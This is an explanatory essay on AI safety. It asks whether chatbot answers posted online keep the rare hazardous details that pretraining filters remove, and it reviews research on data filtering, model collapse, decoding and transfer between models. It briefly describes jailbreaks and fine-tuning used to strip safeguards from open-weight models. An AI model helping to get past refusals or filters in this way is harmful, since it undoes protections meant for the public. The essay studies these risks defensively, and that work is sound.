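# Does machine-written text lose the rare knowledge that makes it hazardous?

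## How filtered models could meet hazardous knowledge in machine-written text

Pretraining data filtering is a safety measure for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers remove documents on hazardous subjects, such as weapons-relevant biology, from the text that a model will learn from. The resulting filtered model should lack hazardous knowledge that an ordinary model would have but decline to share. However, people post a good deal of text from unfiltered models online, and developers gather their next round of training data from the same web. Whether hazardous knowledge can return by this route depends heavily on whether model-written text preserves the rare, exact facts that a dangerous procedure would need, or only the facts that everybody repeats.

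### Why developers remove text

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining. The developer trains it on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each token from the ones before. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, to improve its predictions. The model learns a fact because some sentences are hard to predict without it, and each time training reaches such a sentence, the model is exposed to the fact again.

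Much of that text comes from web crawls, in which a program follows links and saves the pages it finds. The best-known public crawl is Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that goes back to 2008. It takes a new snapshot roughly once a month and covers only publicly accessible pages, according to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, so sites behind a paywall or a login are probably underrepresented. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus, and 100% of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. Such collections run to hundreds of millions of documents, far more than people could check, so software strips out menus, drops duplicates and discards pages that look like junk.

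The cheaper way to keep a model from helping with a weapon is to let it learn everything and then train it to refuse. But refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights, and users can extract it with a jailbreak, a prompt built to slip past the refusals. Anyone who can download the weights can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, until it stops refusing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) counts thousands of open models that have been fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards, and developers cannot recall the copies. Erasing the knowledge after training does not work well either, because current erasure methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning (Rathi and Radford, 2026, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*). Filtering keeps the material out of training, and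 users cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned. For this reason, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences available.

Filtering is not a complete defence. A filtered model can still use hazardous information that a user pastes into the prompt or that a search tool fetches. Results in practice have also been mixed. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the pretraining data of its open model gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues cite a test that found this filtering ineffective. Companies rarely publish what they removed or how much difference it made, so it is worth studying closely a filter whose makers released nearly everything except the removed documents.

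### A filter at work

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to make models ignorant of what they call proxy knowledge, which is harmless knowledge closely related to a hazardous subject. Researchers can test for it in place of the hazardous knowledge, without handling anything dangerous. The paper's filter has two stages.

The first stage is a keyword blocklist. The team had a language model extract technical terms unlikely to appear in ordinary text from 15,231 scientific papers that experts had labelled as proxy material. They then dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, leaving 6,178. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining documents, go directly into the training set. The check is a plain text search, so it takes almost no compute even across 410 million documents.

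The blocklist is so broad that, in the team's own tests, about 40% to 55% of everything it flagged was harmless, though it did flag 98% of the proxy documents. In the second stage, a small classifier, which the team trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, checks each flagged document and restores it if the content looks safe. Running both stages over all the data adds less than 1% to the computation used for training.

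The team's "strong filter" does not use the classifier. It removes any document with two blocked terms, even a harmless one. This eliminated 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or roughly 35 million. The "weak filter" works the same way in the main phase of training and uses the classifier only in a short final phase richer in scientific text. The team trained a model on each filtered version of the data and another on the unfiltered text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on 550 billion tokens. Everything else stayed the same, so differences in the models' knowledge come from the filtering.

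To measure those differences, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public test of about 1,270 multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about biology knowledge that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, while random guessing among the four options should score 25%. They therefore removed the questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a fill-in version of 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options side by side. For each question, they calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and counted the most probable one as its choice.

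| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, fill-in (chance 25%) | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| WMDP-Bio, multiple choice (chance 25%) | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.88% |

With the strong filter, the model did no better than guessing on the fill-in questions, and its general ability barely changed. The EleutherAI team had not expected that removing so much text would do so little harm. They write in their blog post, *Deep Ignorance*, that the result moved them toward thinking developers more often filter too little than too much.

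The result has two limitations. The filtered model's multiple-choice score stayed ten points above chance, which could reflect leftover knowledge or just skill with the format. Also, the unfiltered model beat chance on the fill-in test by only eleven points, so the filter had a modest amount of knowledge to keep out, and these results don't show how well it would work on a far larger model.

Other teams have found effects in the same direction. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a classifier to remove text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which cut the margin above chance by 33%, with no significant loss on harmless tests. The same calculation gives a cut of about 42% for the strong filter on multiple choice, though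 the questions differ. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent fraction was one thirtieth.

All these filters work by keeping material out of training, so later training on that material can undo their effect. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) kept viral proteins out of the training data of models that read protein sequences instead of words. The larger the model, the more this hurt its performance on viral proteins. Further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for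 at most about 80 dollars' worth of computing. That training was deliberate and concentrated, unlike exposure to a stray web page. Still, Rathi and Radford worry that sufficiently large models might learn a dangerous capability from the few samples that slip through a filter.

### From a chat window to a training set

Machine-written text is one way hazardous knowledge could reach a filtered model. Someone asks an unfiltered model a question and posts the answer on a forum or blog, and a crawler saves the page. If the page passes the cleaning software's check for decent English and the hazard filter fails to flag it, a filtered model may be trained on it. Text that gets this far is a carrier, meaning that it brings knowledge from an unfiltered model into the training data of a filtered one.

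Machine-written text is already common on the web. For a Pew study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl's July 2026 snapshot through a detector of AI writing. One in ten pages showed significant signs of AI authorship, as did over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. In 2026 samples, about 10% of .com pages showed these signs, compared with about 1% of university and government pages (.edu and .gov).

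Most posted text never reaches a model. Graf and colleagues measured how much is lost from comments under web articles. They were interested in people who plant text on purpose, but the pipeline treats other comments in much the same way. In their simulation, 71.9% of comments survived when web pages were converted to plain text, and 5.5% of those were on pages that then passed the rule-based, language and quality filters, so about 4% of all comments remained.

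None of those filters checks whether the text is true or safe. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of computer-generated nonsense. Two crawls had captured 36 of its pages, and one page ended up in the finished FineWeb corpus, where the language filter had rated it English with 98.5% confidence. Nepenthes generates text by a much cruder method than a language model uses, so fluent chatbot prose should pass the filters more easily.

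The hazard filter's blocklist has a 98% catch rate, measured on scientific papers, rewrites of them as lectures, exams and articles, and some web pages that a language model had labelled. Its catch rate on chatbot answers in casual language is unknown. A forum answer that explains the same material as a paper in everyday words might contain only one blocked term, or none. The blocklist is also built from English papers for an English corpus, and Casper and colleagues count the web's many languages among the unsolved problems of filtering at scale.

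As a hypothetical example, suppose people post 10,000 chatbot answers on one narrow hazardous topic. If 4% survive the cleaning, 400 are left, and if the hazard filter catches 98% of those, eight reach the filtered model. Eight documents may matter, depending on how many exposures a model needs, but only if they contain the dangerous detail and have it right. That is less likely if machine-written text loses rare knowledge.

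### Tail knowledge and the argument

Some facts are written down far more often than others. Countless documents mention that potters fire glazed bowls in a kiln. But a village pottery's green glaze might come out right only if the kiln cools at a particular rate between two particular temperatures, and only two documents might record those numbers. Such numbers are tail knowledge: facts that appear in very few documents and so lie in the low-frequency end, or tail, of the distribution of text.

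A language model learns what text is likely. Asked a general question about green glazes, it will tend to write what most pages on the subject say and will probably leave out the village's cooling schedule. If it does mention the schedule, it may well fill in the temperatures that a typical glaze would need. Copying fidelity, the probability that a fact held by one model survives into the next through generated text, should therefore be high for the kiln and low for the schedule. When developers train models on the output of earlier models over many generations, the loss can compound into model collapse, in which the text becomes less varied and rare content disappears first.

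Applied to hazardous knowledge, this gives a short argument:

1. Machine-written text loses tail knowledge.
2. The specifics that make hazardous knowledge usable are tail knowledge.
3. Therefore machine-written text carries little hazard.

No published study appears to have tested the whole argument, but research on other questions supports parts of it. For instance, O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from only a small subset of training documents, which is close to the second premise. They use this idea to explain why filtering works on biology but fails on toxic language, and they draw no conclusion about machine-written text.

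The conclusion is also a matter of degree, so it doesn't follow if the premises are only loosely true. In the invented example, if one answer in a hundred states the crucial detail correctly, the eight documents that get through the filter contain an average of 0.08 correct statements, and the argument looks strong. If half the answers state it correctly, the filtered model is trained on about four correct statements.

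Opponents have three reasons to expect the higher figure. First, people who post a model's answer about a rare fact have usually asked for it, and a direct question may elicit details the model would never write unprompted. Second, models sometimes repeat passages of their training data word for word, and a copied passage keeps its rare details even if few documents contained them. Third, a procedure that contains mistakes may still teach the parts that are right. *Deep Ignorance* reports an odd result that makes this somewhat more plausible: training on deliberately falsified biology documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

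## The case that machine-written text is a weak carrier

The reassuring argument depends most on its first premise, that machine-written text loses tail knowledge, and this premise has a good deal of support. A rare fact can drop out at several points between one model and the next. The first model may never have stored it, or may have stored it but produced a likelier word instead. The fact may not come up in the limited text that people generate. A filter that prefers ordinary-looking text may remove it. Each of these losses affects rare facts more than common ones.

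### Losing rare facts by chance

In the simplest case, machine-written text can miss a rare fact by chance, even if the model states every fact at exactly the same rate as its training data did. If a fact appears in a share p of all sentences, n independent sentences all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n.

Suppose that one in 100,000 of the sentences a model writes about pottery gives the cooling schedule for the village glaze described earlier. If people post 100,000 of the model's pottery sentences, the probability that none of them gives the schedule is (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or about 37%. That probability would fall to 0.005% for a fact ten times as common and rise to 90% for a fact a tenth as common.

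A model trained only on those sentences cannot pass on what they lack, so the loss is permanent. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) treat this sampling error as the main cause of model collapse, a term they coined. They distinguish an early stage, in which models lose the tails, from a late stage, in which the output barely resembles the original data. In their simplest mathematical model, where each generation learns perfectly from a finite sample of the one before, the process always ends with a single outcome repeated forever.

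A fact that gets one mention per generation on average has a 63% chance of surviving one copy and about a 16% chance of surviving ten. But the average number of mentions doesn't fall, because the few facts that last ten generations have about six mentions each by then. So chance alone does not reduce a filtered model's expected exposure to a hazardous detail. It can, however, break up a procedure that needs several rare details at once. If five details are copied independently, all five survive one copy only about 10% of the time. Details from the same passage may well be copied together, which would remove even this protection.

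Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured how much of the loss could be due to chance. The first experiment used a trigram model, which predicts each word by counting what followed the previous two words in its training text. Le trained one on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, had it write a text of the same length, trained a new model on that text, and continued for twelve generations. Le counted a word as rare if it was outside the thousand most frequent. The final text contained 20% as many different rare words as Darwin's. The same procedure with *Moby-Dick* left 18%.

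Le then replaced the model with a random draw of words, weighted by their frequency in the previous text. Biologists use the same calculation, called neutral drift, to model the loss of rare gene variants in small populations. The random draw predicted the surviving share of rare words to within three percentage points at every generation, so chance accounts for nearly all of the loss in this very simple model.

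### What the model stores and what it writes

Real language models also lose facts in other ways, and these do lower the average. One is limited capacity. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the company PleIAs about models trained entirely on generated text, cites estimates that a model can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter for random strings and about 2 bits for facts in invented biographies. At 2 bits, the 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and colleagues trained could hold about 1.7 gigabytes of facts. Their training text, at four bytes per token, came to around 2,200 gigabytes. Much of that text is repetitive, but a model of this size still has to leave out a great deal, most likely the facts that appear only once or twice.

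A model can also learn a rare item incorrectly. Le repeated the Darwin experiment with a small transformer (the type of neural network behind modern language models) that writes one character at a time. It misspelled most rare words in the first generation. After six generations, the text's rare-word coverage had fallen to 4% of its original level. A misspelled word, like a wrong temperature in a glaze recipe, is a plausible substitute for the right answer.

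These limits matter less as models grow, and many of the chatbots whose answers people post are far larger than the models in these experiments. For a large model, the stronger mechanism is decoding. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the decoding procedure picks one. Developers usually set this procedure to favor likely tokens. A temperature below 1 exaggerates the differences between probabilities. Top-k decoding considers only the k most likely tokens, and top-p decoding only the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

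Suppose a model is writing about green glazes and must name a firing temperature. It gives 90% to the usual temperature, 6% to the village's, and 1% each to four others (the numbers are invented). With top-p set at 0.9, the usual temperature alone reaches the cutoff, so the model can never choose the village's. With a temperature setting of 0.5 instead, which squares each probability and then rescales the results to add up to 100%, the village's share drops from 6% to about 0.4%.

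Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) note in *FORTIFAI* that common decoding methods would over-represent the most typical text even if the model matched its training data perfectly. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, list low sampling temperature and tight top-k or top-p limits among the choices that prune rare events from generated text before it becomes training data. However, decoding removes only what is unlikely in its context, so a direct question about the village's glaze could make the same settings favour the glaze's temperature.

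### A ceiling that more text cannot lift

If generated text lacks everything below some frequency, then its volume stops mattering. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) works out the consequences. It starts with an idealised learner, a lookup table that answers correctly about any item in its training sample and fails on every other item. The item of rank i appears with probability proportional to i^(−β), where β > 1. This is a power law, which word frequencies also roughly follow.

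Now suppose the learner trains on T examples of generated text that contains only the k most common items, and then faces questions drawn from the real distribution. Leaving out constant factors, its error is

E ≈ T^(−(β−1)/β) + k^(−(β−1))

The first term is the error that shrinks as the learner gets more data. With β = 1.5, it halves whenever the amount of text grows eightfold. The second term is the share of real questions that concern items below the cutoff, and it does not depend on T. If k is 10,000, further text from the same source teaches the learner almost nothing after roughly a million examples.

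The cutoff can also come from the generator's limited training data, not only from decoding. If a generator was trained on T₀ examples, its data covered only about the T₀^(1/β) most common items, so a million examples would give it a cutoff of about 10,000. Each further generation adds another error term of the same size.

Dohmatob and colleagues found similar effects in real networks. They trained a transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. Large answers are rare in this task, because the probability that the answer is k falls off as 1/k². When they trained a new model on the transformer's answers, it failed to learn some divisors that a model trained on correct data had learned. They also fine-tuned Llama 2, a seven-billion-parameter language model, on about 2.2 million Wikipedia passages and had it rewrite the end of each one, with top-p and temperature both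 set to 0.9. The first round of generated text was useful for training up to a point, and the second round was much less useful.

This is the field's most favorable result for the reassuring view. If the details that decide whether a dangerous procedure works lie below the cutoff, a million posted answers contain no more of them than a thousand do. But this holds only if the cutoff removes those details completely. If generation only makes rare details rarer, say by cutting their frequency from 6% to 0.4%, a large enough collection of answers will still contain some.

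### Ten generations of the same model

The best-known experiments on model collapse use OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it continue each passage, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated the cycle. They generated text with beam search, which keeps several of the likeliest partial sentences at every step and so strongly favours typical output. By the ninth generation, the model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. As the later models lost rare truths, they also produced some erroneous sequences that the original model would almost never have written.

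Le ran a gentler version, sampling text at temperature 1 with no top-k or top-p limit and starting each generation from Meta's original weights. After ten generations of training only on the previous model's output, the text still had 59% of its original rare-word coverage. Perplexity on human text, a measure of how badly a model predicts it, rose from 47 to 102.

A loss of 41% is substantial, but the blind draw had predicted a much larger one, with only 0.33 remaining. Le's likely explanation is that rare words kept coming back because every generation started from OPT's original weights, which held everything it had learned before the experiment. Hazardous knowledge could return in a similar way. An unfiltered model already has this knowledge, so each new batch of its answers can restore what earlier copying lost, whereas a filtered model lacks the knowledge to do so. The decline should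 therefore be steepest if most new text comes from filtered models, and much shallower if people keep posting the output of unfiltered ones.

Rare-word coverage also tends to overstate how much knowledge the text preserves, because it counts a rare word that appears anywhere, even in a false sentence. The share of rare facts preserved was therefore probably below 0.59.

Le therefore tested the models' predictions directly, using 20,700 computational linguistics abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of research papers. The abstracts dated from January 2023 to October 2026, after Meta had collected OPT's training data. Each generation trained on 30% human-written abstracts and 70% output from the previous model. Le compared these models with ones trained only on human abstracts by measuring how much probability each gave to the actual words of abstracts it had not seen.

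The models trained partly on generated text did worse by 0.48 nats (a unit of logarithmic probability) per rare word and 0.21 nats per frequent word. This means they gave a typical rare word about 38% less probability than they should have, and a typical frequent word about 19% less. When each generation started from the previous one's weights instead of Meta's, the shortfall for rare words reached 0.83 nats, or about 56% less probability, and was still growing at the end.

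This is direct evidence that models trained on machine-written text get worse at rare content first, even when almost a third of the text is human-written. But it comes from a very small model, so it doesn't show how much a model thousands of times larger would lose.

### Filters that prefer ordinary text

Developers rarely train on generated text without filtering it, and some filters speed up the loss. In another version of the OPT experiment, Le had each generation write twice as much text as the next one needed and kept the half to which the model itself gave the highest probability. After ten generations, rare-word coverage had fallen to 0.05. When Le kept a random half instead, it was 0.57, about the same as with no filter. Keeping the likeliest half also made the writing less varied, with 267 distinct three-word sequences per thousand words, compared with 940 for the random half.

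A rare word makes a passage less likely, so any filter that rewards resemblance to typical text will tend to remove the passage, whether or not it is true. With the trigram models, Le also tried filters that compared the output with human writing, and these left only 1% to 3% of the rare words after twelve generations. In the Darwin experiment, a filter that favoured rare words preserved 56% of them, compared with 20% without it. But it also kept the errors around those words, and the model predicted human text less accurately than with no filter.

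Web text passes through quality filters before training, as the simulation by Graf and colleagues showed, and a filter that scores fluency or typicality could thin out rare details in the same way. But it would do so only once, whereas Le applied the filter in every generation, so its effects compounded. Le also cites other researchers who selected generated text by its similarity to human text, in a setting that mixed the two, and found little effect. The fall to 0.05 shows the direction of such filters' effect, but it shouldn't be used to estimate the size of that effect after a single pass over a web crawl.

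Developers also have a strong reason to reverse the loss, since they want their models to know rare harmless facts. Shabgahi and colleagues change the training procedure so that a model learns only from tokens it doesn't already predict with high confidence. In their tests, models could then train on more than 2.3 times as much generated text before collapsing. A method like this doesn't distinguish rare facts about glazes from rare facts about pathogens. If it becomes common, it will weaken the unintended protection that the loss provides.

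### What a single copy loses

Most of these experiments copy text many times, but hazardous knowledge can get from an unfiltered model into a filtered one's training data in a single copy, which loses much less. In Le's main OPT experiment, the text still had 75% of its rare-word coverage after the first generation. This may be the paper's strongest evidence against the hope that model collapse will keep hazardous details out of circulation.

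Larger experiments with a single copy have had mixed results. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than a thousand models, with up to three billion parameters, on different blends of web text and generated text. Some of the generated text was web pages that a model had rewritten with the original as input. The rest was textbook chapters that a model wrote from what it had learned in training, given little more than a topic.

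Models trained only on rewritten pages did about as well as models trained on web text. Models trained only on machine-written textbooks were notably worse at predicting human writing in many subject areas, much as the theory of model collapse would suggest. A chatbot's answer is usually more like these textbooks than like a rewritten page, because the model has no source to copy from. Still, the damage was limited. A blend of one-third textbooks and two-thirds web text beat web text alone once the training data exceeded about 20 billion tokens, and the generated text had only a slightly narrower vocabulary than the web.

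An average over all words can hide the loss of details, and a study of medical records suggests that it does. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a language model rewrote clinical notes five times, each time from its own previous version. After every round, the researchers trained other models on the rewritten notes. These models' performance at predicting hospital readmission stayed stable, but their performance at assigning diagnosis codes, which depends on small details in the notes, declined with each round, sometimes by a large margin. The notes kept their general meaning but lost details, even though the model always had a text to work from.

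A new model trained on generated text is also unlikely to recover what that text left out. The PleIAs team built its whole training set by having models write questions and answers based on about 58,700 Wikipedia articles. They then asked their largest model about 600 Wikipedia subjects outside that set. It declined to answer for 67% of them, compared with 20% of the subjects it had trained on. When it did answer, its checkable claims were 62% accurate, compared with 82% for subjects it had trained on. A comparable model trained on the web declined 7% of the time and was 81% accurate.

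Part of the 67% reflects deliberate training, because the team included many examples of refusing or hedging. That training doesn't explain the drop in accuracy as easily. *It's All Training* supports the narrow claim that a model does not recover a missing fact from the facts around it. Less reassuringly, the same model was quite accurate on the subjects that the generated text did cover.

### How narrow are current models?

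Experiments on collapse mostly use small or old models, so it helps to measure directly how much of the available knowledge current chatbots put into their answers. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) did this in *What and Whose Knowledge?* for 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. They asked each model about 155 topics in 200 different ways, such as by requesting an essay. They then split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing.

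They then calculated the effective number of different claims for each topic. A model that made 100 claims equally often would score 100, but one that made the same 100 claims and repeated a few of them most of the time would score much lower. (Formally, the score is the exponential of the entropy of the claims.) For comparison, they did the same for the top 40 web pages from a Google search on each topic.

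All 27 models scored below the web search results, which averaged 3,110. The best model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621, and a typical model answering from memory scored around 940. The paper shows the most frequent claims for four topics. These were general statements, and the fifth most common appeared only about half as often as the first. Larger models also produced a narrower range of claims than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise more and so settle more firmly on one way of answering. If so, people who post answers from the most capable models may be posting only some of the facts those models contain.

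In every model family except Qwen, newer models tended to make more varied claims than older ones, which counts against the reassuring view because that view relies on models being narrow. The increases were especially large for GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. GPT-5's score for variety was already 84% of the score for search results, though the true gap is somewhat larger because the method understates the variety of the web pages.

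The study also left out obscure subjects, since every topic with a historical or national focus needed a reasonably developed Wikipedia page. It measures how broadly models cover well-known subjects, and models may do better or worse on a subject that only two documents describe.

The number of different models also matters. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. Each copy trained on its own portion, and the copies then trained on their pooled output for ten rounds. The single model did best at first but deteriorated quickly, and the group of four performed best on average over the ten rounds. The single model's decline was steeper when larger models were used, though no model had more than about 355 million parameters. If the pattern holds at full scale,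 a web filled by two or three chatbots would lose rare knowledge faster than one filled by many different models.

### What the view predicts for hazardous text

Together, these mechanisms should make machine-written text on a hazardous subject mostly broad summary. It would describe the field and its general principles but leave out the few details that determine whether an attempt works.

Decoding could make a large difference in the earlier illustration, in which eight posted answers got past every filter. If each answer had a 6% chance of giving the crucial detail correctly, the eight would contain about 0.5 correct statements on average. If the chance were 0.4%, they would contain about 0.03. Getting one correct statement into the training data would then take, on average, about 250 answers that survived every filter, or more than 300,000 posted answers at the survival rates assumed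 in the illustration.

Researchers could also test this view on harmless subjects, such as an obscure craft. If the view is right, chatbot answers that people have posted about the craft should give its rare figures correctly much less often than human-written pages do. A model trained on those answers should improve on general questions about the craft but stay near chance on questions about the figures. That gap should widen if researchers first filter the answers to favor typical text.

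## The case that it can still carry hazardous detail

Opponents of the reassuring argument object that most collapse experiments don't resemble the web, though they can accept that every copy loses rare facts. In those experiments, each model's output replaces the older text, so later models never see the originals, and nobody prompts the models for specific information. Rare facts can last much longer under other conditions.

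### Old text stays available

In Shumailov and colleagues' best-known experiment, each generation trained on text from the previous model instead of the original text. Real training sets can still include the original text. A forum post from 2015 may still be online in 2026, and if it isn't, Common Crawl may have a copy.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing training data with generated text and adding generated text to it. They used TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories that OpenAI's models wrote but the experiment treated as the original data. The team trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on the collection, had each one write a new collection of the same size, and then trained the next model from scratch. When the new stories replaced the old ones, each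 generation predicted the original stories less well than the last. When the team added the new stories to all the earlier ones, later models did at least as well as the first. The larger amount of text doesn't explain the difference, because models trained on an equal amount of purely generated stories still got worse, though more slowly.

The paper also gives an exact result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If E₁ is the average error of the first model, the error after n generations is

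replacing the data: n × E₁

accumulating the data: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E₁, which never exceeds 1.65 × E₁

When batches accumulate, the nth batch is 1/n of the training data, so its noise adds only 1/n² to the squared error. Ott (2025) later proved in *Context Collapse* that, for similarly simple models, collapse is certain unless the data grow fast enough or developers retain the old data.

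These results concern average error, but Le also measured how much rare-word coverage remains when some of each generation's text is fresh human writing. The table gives the share of the original coverage left after twelve generations of the word-counting model trained on Darwin and after ten generations of OPT-125m.

| Training text in each generation | Darwin model | OPT-125m |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 20% | 59% |
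| 10% fresh | 49% | 69% |
| 30% fresh | 75% | 81% |
| 50% fresh | 86% | 89% |
| All past text kept | 100% | not tested |

Even a little fresh text helps a lot, because each new sample brings back different rare words. The 100% coverage is weak evidence, because coverage counts the words in the training text, which always includes the original book. The model still got somewhat worse at predicting human writing, with perplexity rising to 1.3 times its starting value.

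Accumulation doesn't help a filtered model in the same way, however, because the filter removes old human documents on hazardous subjects along with new ones. On those subjects, the filtered model's situation resembles the replacement experiment, with whatever machine-written text gets past the filter replacing the originals. But accumulation does preserve the knowledge of the unfiltered models, whose answers people post.

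### Disagreement about what collapse means

Researchers also disagree about what counts as model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions. Some concern average error on real data. Others concern the distribution of the model's output, such as whether rare content disappears. Another is based on whether extra data still improves a model at the usual rate.

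The same result can therefore count as collapse for one team and not for another. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the same graph showed that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

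For hazardous knowledge, the definition that matters most is the disappearance of rare content. Average error can stay steady while rare facts vanish, because each one contributes almost nothing to the average. This weakens the opponents' use of the 1.65 limit, which doesn't measure whether any particular fact survives. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no work connecting the loss of rare content to whether data accumulate or get replaced. Le's runs have begun to test that connection, but only in small models.

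Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that total collapse could be extremely slow. In Shumailov and colleagues' simplest model, the expected number of generations before only one outcome remains is proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by its entropy (a measure of its variety). With roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before they noticed anything. But a rare fact can disappear long before total collapse. If its expected number of mentions is one, it has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation.

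These critics of the collapse literature partly agree with the reassuring side about rare content. They expect no catastrophic decline in general ability, but they do expect some real tail data to be lost, and they say it is unclear how much or how quickly. Xie and Hu are more alarmed, writing in their review that collapse can appear within a few generations when too little fresh human text is added, and that even a small proportion of generated data can trigger it. They too list retaining real data among the remedies.

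### People ask for particular things

In Le's OPT runs, the model started every passage from nothing and wrote whatever came out. Chatbot users type questions. If a model would mention the village pottery's cooling schedule in only one of 100,000 unprompted sentences about pottery, then the number of times the schedule turns up online depends mostly on how many people ask about that glaze. Sampling at random tells us little about that number. (Whether models answer such questions correctly is a separate matter.)

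Some collapse experiments use human-written prompts, and their results vary widely with the decoding method. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, gave models the first 256 tokens of a Wikipedia passage and had them write the next 256. Each new generation trained on the previous one's continuations. After nine rounds of plain sampling, the perplexity of SmolLM2, a small model, on human text rose only from 13.4 to 14.8. It reached 21.8 with top-p set at 0.95, and 90 when the model always chose the most likely token.

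Beam search, the method that Shumailov and colleagues used, did almost as much damage, with a perplexity of 89. Drayson and colleagues left both methods out of their later experiments because the collapse they cause is unrealistic. The older GPT-2 degraded more, with its perplexity doubling from 29 to 59 even with plain sampling. So beam search probably explains much, but not all, of the decline into jackrabbits. The figure of 14.8 doesn't prove that rare facts survive, because perplexity is another average and the Wikipedia openings didn't test for any particular fact.

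### One copy from the source

The number of generations matters only if the models whose answers people post are themselves many copies away from human writing. Unfiltered models aren't, because their developers can train them on the original papers and forum posts as well as newer text. A filtered model trained on a chatbot's answer may therefore be just one copy away from a model trained on the original.

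Something like this has probably happened by accident. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that the company trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and the paper says the base model may have acquired knowledge from them indirectly. DeepSeek's researchers told the paper's referees that R1 did not learn by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The case shows that a company can unintentionally train its model on answers from another company's model, but not how much knowledge the model acquires that way.

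Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, studied this kind of transfer directly. They fine-tuned three copies of OPT-350m, a small language model, each on its own private set of questions. One set covered physics, chemistry and biology, another grade-school mathematics, and the third grade-school science. The models then answered questions from their own sets, and all three trained on the pooled results for 15 generations.

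Without the pooled text, a model's loss (its average prediction error) was about 3 on another model's task, compared with about 2 for the model that had trained on that task. When the pooled text made up half of the training data, both had a loss of about 2. The models had learned things from each other's output that were missing from their own data, though they also became more alike.

This is the closest published result to the one-copy argument, but its conditions favoured transfer. Each model supplied about a sixth of the others' training data, a far greater concentration than any hazardous topic would have in a web crawl. The pooled text also included questions from the private sets, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the style of the questions. A lower average loss also doesn't show that a model learned any rare fact.

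Le's paper provides a way to calculate the difference between one copy and many. Suppose each generation trains on a mixture of fresh text and the previous model's output, and that the facts themselves never change (as the facts of chemistry don't). Let q(t) be the share of a group of facts that generation t holds, f the chance that fresh data supply a given fact, and s the copying fidelity. Then

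q(t+1) = f + (1 − f) · s · q(t)

The new model gets a fact from fresh data with probability f. If the fresh data lack it, the model can still get it from the previous generation, provided that generation held the fact and passed it on. Note that f is not the proportion of fresh text. In the Darwin experiment, a corpus that was 10% fresh got 15% of the rare words from its fresh part alone. Over many generations, the share of facts settles at

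q = f / (1 − (1 − f) · s)

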